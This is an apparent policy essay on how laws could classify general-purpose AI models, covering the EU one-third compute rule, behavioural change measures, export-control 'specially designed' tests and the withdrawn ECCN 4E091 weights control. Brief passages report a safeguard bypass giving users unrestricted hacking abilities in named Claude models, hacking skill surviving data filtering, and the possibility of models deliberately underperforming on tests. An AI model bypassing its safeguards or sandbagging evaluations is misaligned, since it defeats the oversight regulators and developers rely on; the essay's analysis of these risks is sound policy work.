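Even if Kimi's hacking ability had been completely removed, its breadth would hardly have changed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint training across "hundreds of downstream domains", and hacking would be only one of them. The separate rules for dangerous abilities should cover this kind of removal.

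### Restricting the product and leaving the model alone

The last route, filtering, is the cheapest. For example, a company can put an unmodified chatbot model into a hospital app, instruct it to discuss only discharge letters, and add a filter that blocks everything else. The app will fail a breadth test even though the model inside it will pass.

EU law classifies a model separately from the product that contains it. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds its own general-purpose model into its own product must meet the duties for general-purpose models as well as any that apply to the product. If the company bought the model from someone else in the EU, the original developer has the model duties and the company has only those for the product.

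For other laws, whether to test the app or the model depends on who can access the model directly. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, hospital staff can use it only through the app, unless they get around the restrictions as AI Dungeon players did. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the app, so testing the app would show almost nothing about what people can do with the model.

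### The EU's one-third rule

A medical company that fine-tunes a frontier model may become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission treats the company as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

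Suppose the frontier model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The medical company trains it further on a billion tokens of clinical text, which takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.005% of the original figure. This is far below one third, so the company clearly doesn't become the provider. To pass one third, it would need about 6.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 67 million books.

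The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore treat two companies that train on identical medical data differently if one had picked a bigger model.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.4 trillion tokens in this example. The company's limit is then about a fifth of what it would have been if the frontier developer had disclosed its compute, which is slightly odd because the company doesn't control that disclosure.

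A company that passed the limit would have to document only its own modification. But because the original model has systemic risk, the law would presume that the modified one does too, and the company would have to notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently pass the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Further training raised Kimi's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 33.3% to 81%. If another company had done this to K3 with a quarter of the original compute, the training would have fallen below the one-third figure used to identify significant changes. That figure is only indicative, so the Commission could perhaps still act on the change itself.

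The rule also does not determine whether the medical model is general. It determines who has to complete the paperwork, and the answer could be the same for a fine-tuned model that can still do everything and one that can only write letters.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change directly. Their report for the Joint Research Centre reuses the four-domain test from Burden and colleagues' framework. The evaluator scores the model before and after the modification and adds up the differences, ignoring whether each score rose or fell:

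d = |original₁ − modified₁| + … + |original₄ − modified₄|

The table applies this to invented scores for the frontier model, the medical fine-tune, and a small medical model the company made by heavy pruning.

| Domain | Original | Medical fine-tune | Pruned medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
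| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **4.9** | **3.1** |
| **Total change, d** | | **0.5** | **7.6** |

At a cutoff of 4.0, the fine-tune is still general and has barely changed, while the pruned model has changed a great deal and is no longer general. The distance measures count change in either direction, so a regulator would still have to look at the scores themselves. Someone who read only the last row might think the pruned model deserved more regulation because it looks new. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they aren't trying to determine when a modified model stops being general-purpose.

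Their test also omits knowledge from its four domains, so fine-tuning could have added a great deal of medical knowledge without changing d. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the loss of sensitivity from using only four domains minor, but it could be large for specialised models, which often differ from the original mainly in knowledge.

An alternative in the same report compares the two models' answers question by question. Its measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

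CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA equals 1 if the models always agree with full confidence and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. Suppose the original model answers 70% of the questions on a four-option medical exam correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 90% correctly. By chance they would agree 64% of the time. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.33. On a history exam where both score 80% and agree on 95% of the questions, CAPA is 0.86. The medical training changed the model's answers much more in medicine than in history.

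Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first measure because the EU definition concerns a wide range of tasks, and they think that getting better at a few specific tasks shouldn't make a model new. On that view the medical fine-tune is still the same model, as it is under the one-third rule. A regulator who used CAPA on a medical exam could easily reach the opposite verdict. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure and call setting one a policy choice.

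They would eventually like to predict the change from figures that are easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of data. That requires experiments on each common modification method, because methods differ in how much they change a model for the same compute. They also warn that removing abilities is much easier than adding them. This warning is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' results only if "removing" includes damage that further training can repair.

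### Measuring whether a model "can easily be modified"

The US bill would cover a system that "can easily be modified" to match people across a broad range of tasks. This clause makes little difference for the medical fine-tune, which probably does about as well as the original without any modification. It matters for the pruned model, which is narrow today but might be broadened later.

To apply it, an evaluator could give a competent team a budget of $1,000, then $10,000, then $100,000, and record the smallest budget that is enough to get the model over the breadth cutoff. The law would have to state how small that budget must be for the change to count as easy, and how skilled the team should be.

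Pacchiardi and colleagues list money, compute, and the amount and variety of data as possible measures of a modification, either in absolute terms or relative to the original model. Absolute cost is the better measure here because a $1 million modification to a model that cost $200 million to train is only 0.5% of the training cost, but most people can't afford it.

Compute alone would also be a misleading measure. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest attempts to restore the missing knowledge took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. Creating the underlying datasets and tests had cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good data and the experts needed to produce it.

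A measured cost is only an upper limit. If one team fails with $10,000, another might succeed next year with a better method. Because prison sentences are at stake, the law should specify the date as well as the budget.

The cost of restoring a model's breadth should also be compared with the cost of the alternatives. Anyone can make a chess engine "general" by attaching a chatbot to it, but that doesn't show that the engine itself was easy to modify. There is also little point in spending $40,000 to restore the breadth of a pruned medical model if an equally good general model is free to download, unless the restored model would be less closely supervised. Otherwise, restoring it makes sense only if the result is better or cheaper than the alternatives.

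### Whether inherited breadth should count

The argument for counting inherited breadth is that calling a model medical doesn't change what it can do. If the medical company publishes its fine-tuned model, a person who wants help with fraud can use it almost as well as the original. Exempting it would also make the law easy to evade, since a developer could train any general model on medical text for a week and call it a medical product. And if general systems are dangerous because nobody can list everything they can do, the same danger applies to the fine-tuned model.

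The case against classifying a model by its ancestry is that nearly every specialised product would count as general. Tools that write discharge letters, summarise contracts or teach spelling may all contain a fine-tuned foundation model, but most of them let users do very little. Regulating each one would repeat work that the original developer has already done. It might also push companies to train models from scratch on narrow data, and these could be worse at the job. If a court considered ancestry alone, a developer who had really removed most of a model's abilities would get no credit.

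The first argument is strongest for products that give people access to the model itself, and the second for restricted apps. It makes sense to count the breadth that users can reach, or could restore within a stated budget, regardless of where the model came from. The published medical fine-tune would then be general. The hospital app would be narrow as long as its developer kept the model on its own servers and the restrictions held up under testing. The developer of the original model would keep its own duties. The pruned model would count as narrow if both the breadth test and the restoration test showed that it was.

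This approach is expensive because classifying one product could take two or three tests. For mild duties like the EU's, it is probably simpler to leave responsibility with the original developer unless someone changes the model substantially, as the Commission does. A small company that can't afford the tests will prefer to point to what it designed the product to do.

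## Asking what a model was designed for: the "specially designed" rule in export control

US export control law has a detailed rule for deciding what a product was designed to do. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. If they covered only complete fighter jets, a hostile government could buy the parts and assemble them. But a fighter contains thousands of bolts, hoses and pumps, many of which would also fit an airliner or a tractor, so controlling every part that fits would mean requiring licences for ordinary hardware. Many controls therefore apply only to items that are "specially designed" for a controlled use.

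The State and Commerce Departments each keep a list of controlled items. State's list covers weapons and other defence articles. Commerce's list mostly covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The departments define "specially designed" separately, State at 22 CFR 120.41 and Commerce at 15 CFR 772.1. The two definitions are essentially the same, according to *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), a guide from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Both first catch a large group of items and then release some of them.

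### What the definition catches and releases

The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the performance or functions in the list entry, as BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* puts it. eCFR's *Specially designed*, the online text of the State Department's version, gives the example of an underwater vehicle that carries divers from a submarine and can dock with it. The first step also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a controlled item, a much broader test that on its own would catch every screw in a fighter jet.

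The second step releases parts, accessories and software on any one of these grounds:

| Ground for release | What the exporter has to show | Does it need records from development? |
|---|---|---|
| Official ruling | The government has ruled that the item doesn't need this control | No |
| Minor hardware | The item is a screw, spring, wire or something else on a short list | No |
| Equivalence | It does the same job equally well as a part in an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product that has reached production, and any change in form is only to make it fit | No |
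| Dual development | The developer knew it would serve both controlled products and uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones | Yes |
| General purpose | The developer had no particular product or type of product in mind | Yes |

Commerce has a sixth ground, a variant of dual development for its most lightly controlled entries. The second step doesn't apply to complete products, materials or technical information, so "peculiarly responsible" is the only test for them.

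### Two versions of a fuel pump

BIS explains equivalence with the example of a fuel pump. A manufacturer makes the pump for a lightly controlled civilian aircraft that is already in production. It then changes only the pump's shape, so that the pump fits a military aircraft. The first step catches the new version because it is a component for a military aircraft. The second step releases it because it works exactly as the civilian pump does and its shape changed only for fit.

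In the other version, the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at a higher pressure. This pump isn't equivalent to the civilian one, so it can't be released on that ground. It could still be released if records from the time of development show that the engineers developed it for civilian aircraft too. If they developed it only for the military aircraft, it wouldn't help that civilian airlines later bought most of the pumps, because first use and market share don't count under the grounds based on development.

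However, if the stronger pump later went into a lightly controlled civilian aircraft in production, the equivalence ground would release it, whatever its designers had intended. "Specially designed" status therefore depends only partly on design, and a part can lose it years after it was designed because ordinary products have started to use it.

### The 2013 reform and the compliance burden

Before 2013, "specially designed" had no consistent meaning. The State Department's rules depended on whether an item had been designed, adapted or modified for a military use. Commerce defined the phrase only for missile technology, and its definition covered only items with no other use. Read literally, the State Department's test could cover an ordinary bolt shortened for a tank, while Commerce's could exempt a missile part that had even one civilian customer.

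In June 2012, Commerce proposed the present definition in BIS's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), as part of a wider reform of export controls. The two departments coordinated their final versions, according to the National Law Review, and both took effect in October 2013. The drafters wanted objective criteria. For example, they released screws, bolts and similar hardware by name rather than releasing "insignificant" parts, a term that exporters and officials could have disputed.

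The resulting definition is precise but long. Visual Compliance's *The New "Specially Designed" Definition*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance software, puts Commerce's version at about 1,700 words over four pages. An exporter may have to apply the definition to one product up to three times, once for the State Department's list and twice for Commerce's. The law firm Steptoe says it is often unclear which properties make a product meet the control.

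Small companies seem to bear more of this burden. When the State Department revised another part of its list in 2016, one commenter said that small businesses were at a substantial cost disadvantage against large ones with their own lawyers. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the department accepted the point and said it had increased its outreach to small businesses. These complaints don't show how often exporters misclassify products. Exporters can usually classify their own products, so officials probably never see many of their mistakes.

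An exporter who thinks the definition wrongly covers a part or piece of software can ask for a ruling. BIS can release an item that meets none of the other grounds for release, but only if the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all agree. An AI regulator would probably want a similar procedure for unusual cases, though requiring three departments to agree is likely to make decisions slower.

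### Applying the two steps to AI models

The definition matters only where a list entry uses the phrase, so applying it to breadth requires a hypothetical entry. Suppose a law controlled "software specially designed to perform a wide range of distinct tasks" and borrowed Commerce's definition. The release for general-purpose software would also have to be adapted. It concerns software that isn't made for a particular machine, such as one type of aircraft, which is true of almost every language model. The closest equivalent for AI is a model that isn't made for a particular kind of task.

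The first step doesn't catch a transcription model trained from scratch on recordings and transcripts, because nothing in its development gave it a wide range of abilities.

A model trained from scratch to predict the shapes of proteins is also not covered. Biologists have adapted such models to other problems, but only after the original model was developed. A regulator applying this test therefore doesn't have to decide whether three or four problems in molecular biology count as a wide range, at least for the original model.

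A control on software specially designed to create toxins could too easily exclude the same model. The model's knowledge of proteins is as useful for designing medicines as for designing poisons, so it is hard to call that knowledge peculiarly responsible for the poisons. Even if the first step caught the model, records showing that its developer expected both uses might release it. That result is reasonable for a fuel pump but too lenient for a tool that could help someone make a biological weapon.

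**A legal fine-tune** of a frontier model is the hardest of the three cases. Its breadth comes from the original developer's training, and the legal company only added training on contracts and judgments. If the law counts only the legal company's work as development, the first step doesn't catch the model, and the law becomes easy to evade. Counting the original training as well would catch both the fine-tuned model and the frontier model at the first step.

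The second step then gives an absurd result, because it makes the specialised model harder to exempt than the general one. The frontier model is exempt as general-purpose software because its developer had no particular task in mind. The legal company did have one, so it can't use that ground. It can't rely on equivalence with the frontier model either, since its training improved the model's legal work, much as stronger materials improved the pump. It might still qualify through dual development, but it would need records to prove it.

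### Why general purpose counts in opposite directions

Under export law, an item's general-purpose nature is a reason to release it from control. The danger is supposed to come from special military properties, and requiring a licence for a part that anyone can buy would burden trade without stopping many weapons. Proposals such as Aguirre's instead treat a model's breadth as a reason for control, because it is part of what makes the model dangerous.

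A law on general AI would therefore have to reverse the test, controlling general models by some other measure and using "specially designed" to exempt narrow ones. BIS notes that some entries on Commerce's list already use the phrase to exclude items from control, in which case the exporter applies only the first step.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reprints an entry on tools for breaking into computers and phones. The entry covers products that get past a device's access controls and extract its raw data, but it exempts items "specially designed and limited to jail-breaking or rooting", which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions from a device. A tool designed for that purpose is therefore not exempt if it also does other things.

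The table compares a control and an exemption based on these two kinds of wording.

| Model | Control on models "specially designed" for breadth | Exemption for models "specially designed and limited to" one kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription model | Not caught | Exempt |
| Protein model | Not caught | Exempt if protein problems are one kind of work |
| Legal fine-tune | Depends on whose development counts | Not exempt, because it can still do much else |
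| Original frontier model | Caught, then released as general-purpose | Not exempt |

The exemption gives much more sensible results. It also resembles Aguirre's safe harbour, which requires both a limited scope and a specific design, and the European Commission's examples of models trained specifically for one task. But "limited to" brings back the problem of measuring breadth, because somebody has to determine what else the model can do.

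### Abilities that nobody designed in

The first step of the "specially designed" rule covers properties that exist "as a result of development" and doesn't mention intention. OpenAI didn't intend or predict some of GPT-4's abilities, but they resulted from its training as much as the planned ones did. This weakens any argument that OpenAI didn't specially design the model for the unplanned ones.

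"Peculiarly" is harder to apply. An engineer can point to the equipment on the underwater vehicle that docks with a submarine, but nobody can yet point to the part of a large language model that writes contracts. Michaud and colleagues didn't find a separate part for Python either when they tried pruning.

The cause is easier to look for in the training data. An evaluator could compare a model trained with certain material to one trained without it. If leaving the material out weakens only the ability in question, that material was peculiarly responsible for it. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this test when they filtered training data to keep certain biology out of their models, without lowering results in other subjects.

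Kimi K3.1 Pro is a less clear case. Most of its hacking skill survived Moonshot's filtering because it came from general training on code. That training also makes the model a good programmer, so it is hardly peculiarly responsible for the hacking skill.

The test works even less well for breadth. A developer can remove any one subject from the training data and still get a general model, so no single subject is peculiarly responsible for its breadth. The best candidate is the size and variety of the training as a whole. The US government used the size of the training as the measure in its first control on AI model weights.

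### ECCN 4E091 and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added ECCN 4E091 to its export control list. The entry covered the parameters, or weights, of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations, regardless of what the developer had designed the models to do. That threshold is ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

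BIS focused on the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Outsiders can often find or reconstruct a model's architecture and code, but training new weights for a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips. A thief can also immediately send copies of stolen weights anywhere. The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with exceptions for some low-risk destinations and recipients. It added no restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

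The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that the count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning. If a closed frontier model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, a version fine-tuned for legal work would have been over the threshold before the legal company added any training. Counting operations is simpler than asking what the company designed, but the count doesn't fall when a company makes a model narrower.

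Commerce exempted models whose weights were already widely available, as well as closed models less powerful than the most advanced of these open models, even above 10^26 operations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The second exemption is similar to the equivalence ground for the fuel pump, since there is little point in controlling something when a better version is freely available. It also meant that compute alone didn't determine whether a model was controlled. To use the exemption, a company had to compare its model's abilities with those of the best open model, and that comparison would change whenever somebody released a better open model.

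Companies never had to comply with the entry. The compliance date was 15 May 2025, but Commerce announced two days earlier that it would rescind the whole rule, and its export chief told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the change was a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

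Commerce formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes in the new rule, and none of them is a replacement control on models. The rule mainly covers advanced chips. For instance, it requires a licence to supply them to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep such companies from using American chips to train advanced models.

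The closest thing to a successor was a letter of 12 June 2026, in which Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two named models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could give users access to unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and it then withdrew all the controls after reassessing the risks (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

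The letter named models and had no test of generality, compute or design. Naming models avoids disputes about where the threshold is, but other developers can't tell whether their models might be named next. A release ruling for a pump requires joint review, but the head of BIS told Congress that the letter had no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

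The letter also left unclear what kind of item an AI model is. The 2025 rule described models as "software programs" but listed their weights under "technology", meaning technical information. Mayer Brown reads the letter as possibly treating a whole model as technology for the first time. This would matter under a design test, because the release grounds apply to software but not to technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over weights probably releases technology, but calls it a stretch to say the same of answering a user's prompt, since the user never sees the weights or the code.

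Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could next use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. Hacking ability would be an easier parameter to define than breadth.

### Development records as evidence

Development records have some advantages over test scores. They exist before training begins, which is when Aguirre's proposal requires a finding on generality. A model can't deliberately underperform on them, and they don't go out of date when a benchmark becomes too easy. For a small company, keeping planning documents is also much cheaper than paying for several rounds of testing.

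Under the State Department definition in the eCFR, documents used to show a developer's purpose must date from the time of development and must together establish that purpose. They can include early design information, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts. Without such documents, the exporter can't use the two grounds that depend on them. This prevents a company from inventing an innocent purpose after officials start asking questions.

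It doesn't prevent a company that knows the law from writing favorable documents from the start. A developer could describe a general model as a legal assistant in every planning memo. Customer contracts are somewhat better evidence because they involve outsiders, but a law firm might sign one for a general model.

Export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A company that fine-tunes a frontier model on legal contracts knows that the result can almost certainly still write code and translate French, so it couldn't credibly claim that it expected the model to do only legal work.

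Sometimes the company being regulated doesn't have records of how the item was developed. BIS gives the example of a company classifying a component that another manufacturer developed 20 years earlier. If the company doesn't know that history, it can't use the grounds based on development, though it can still try the one based on equivalence. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can document its own training, but perhaps not how the original developer chose the data that made the model general.

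The most serious weakness of relying on records of purpose is that a model may not turn out as its developer intended. Moonshot's records would presumably show a sincere effort to make Kimi worse at hacking, yet the released model was still good at it. A regulator who relied on those records would have underestimated the model. A regulator could also overestimate a model if its developer set out to build a general one but produced one that does nothing well.

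Factual records are more useful than statements of purpose. The most informative are the training data list, the starting model's identity and the developer's own test results. If a company trained a model from scratch on only protein sequences, a regulator could reasonably accept the records and test only a sample of such models. If the company started from a general model, no statement of purpose should be enough, and the company should have to show by testing that the new model can no longer perform a broad range of tasks.

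When the developer's records and the model's test scores conflict about what the model can do, the regulator should normally rely on the scores, provided the test was sound. The records are better evidence of what the developer knew, which matters a great deal if the penalty is prison. A developer who honestly tried to make a narrow model and accidentally made a broad one shouldn't be treated as a criminal, but the model should still count as general.
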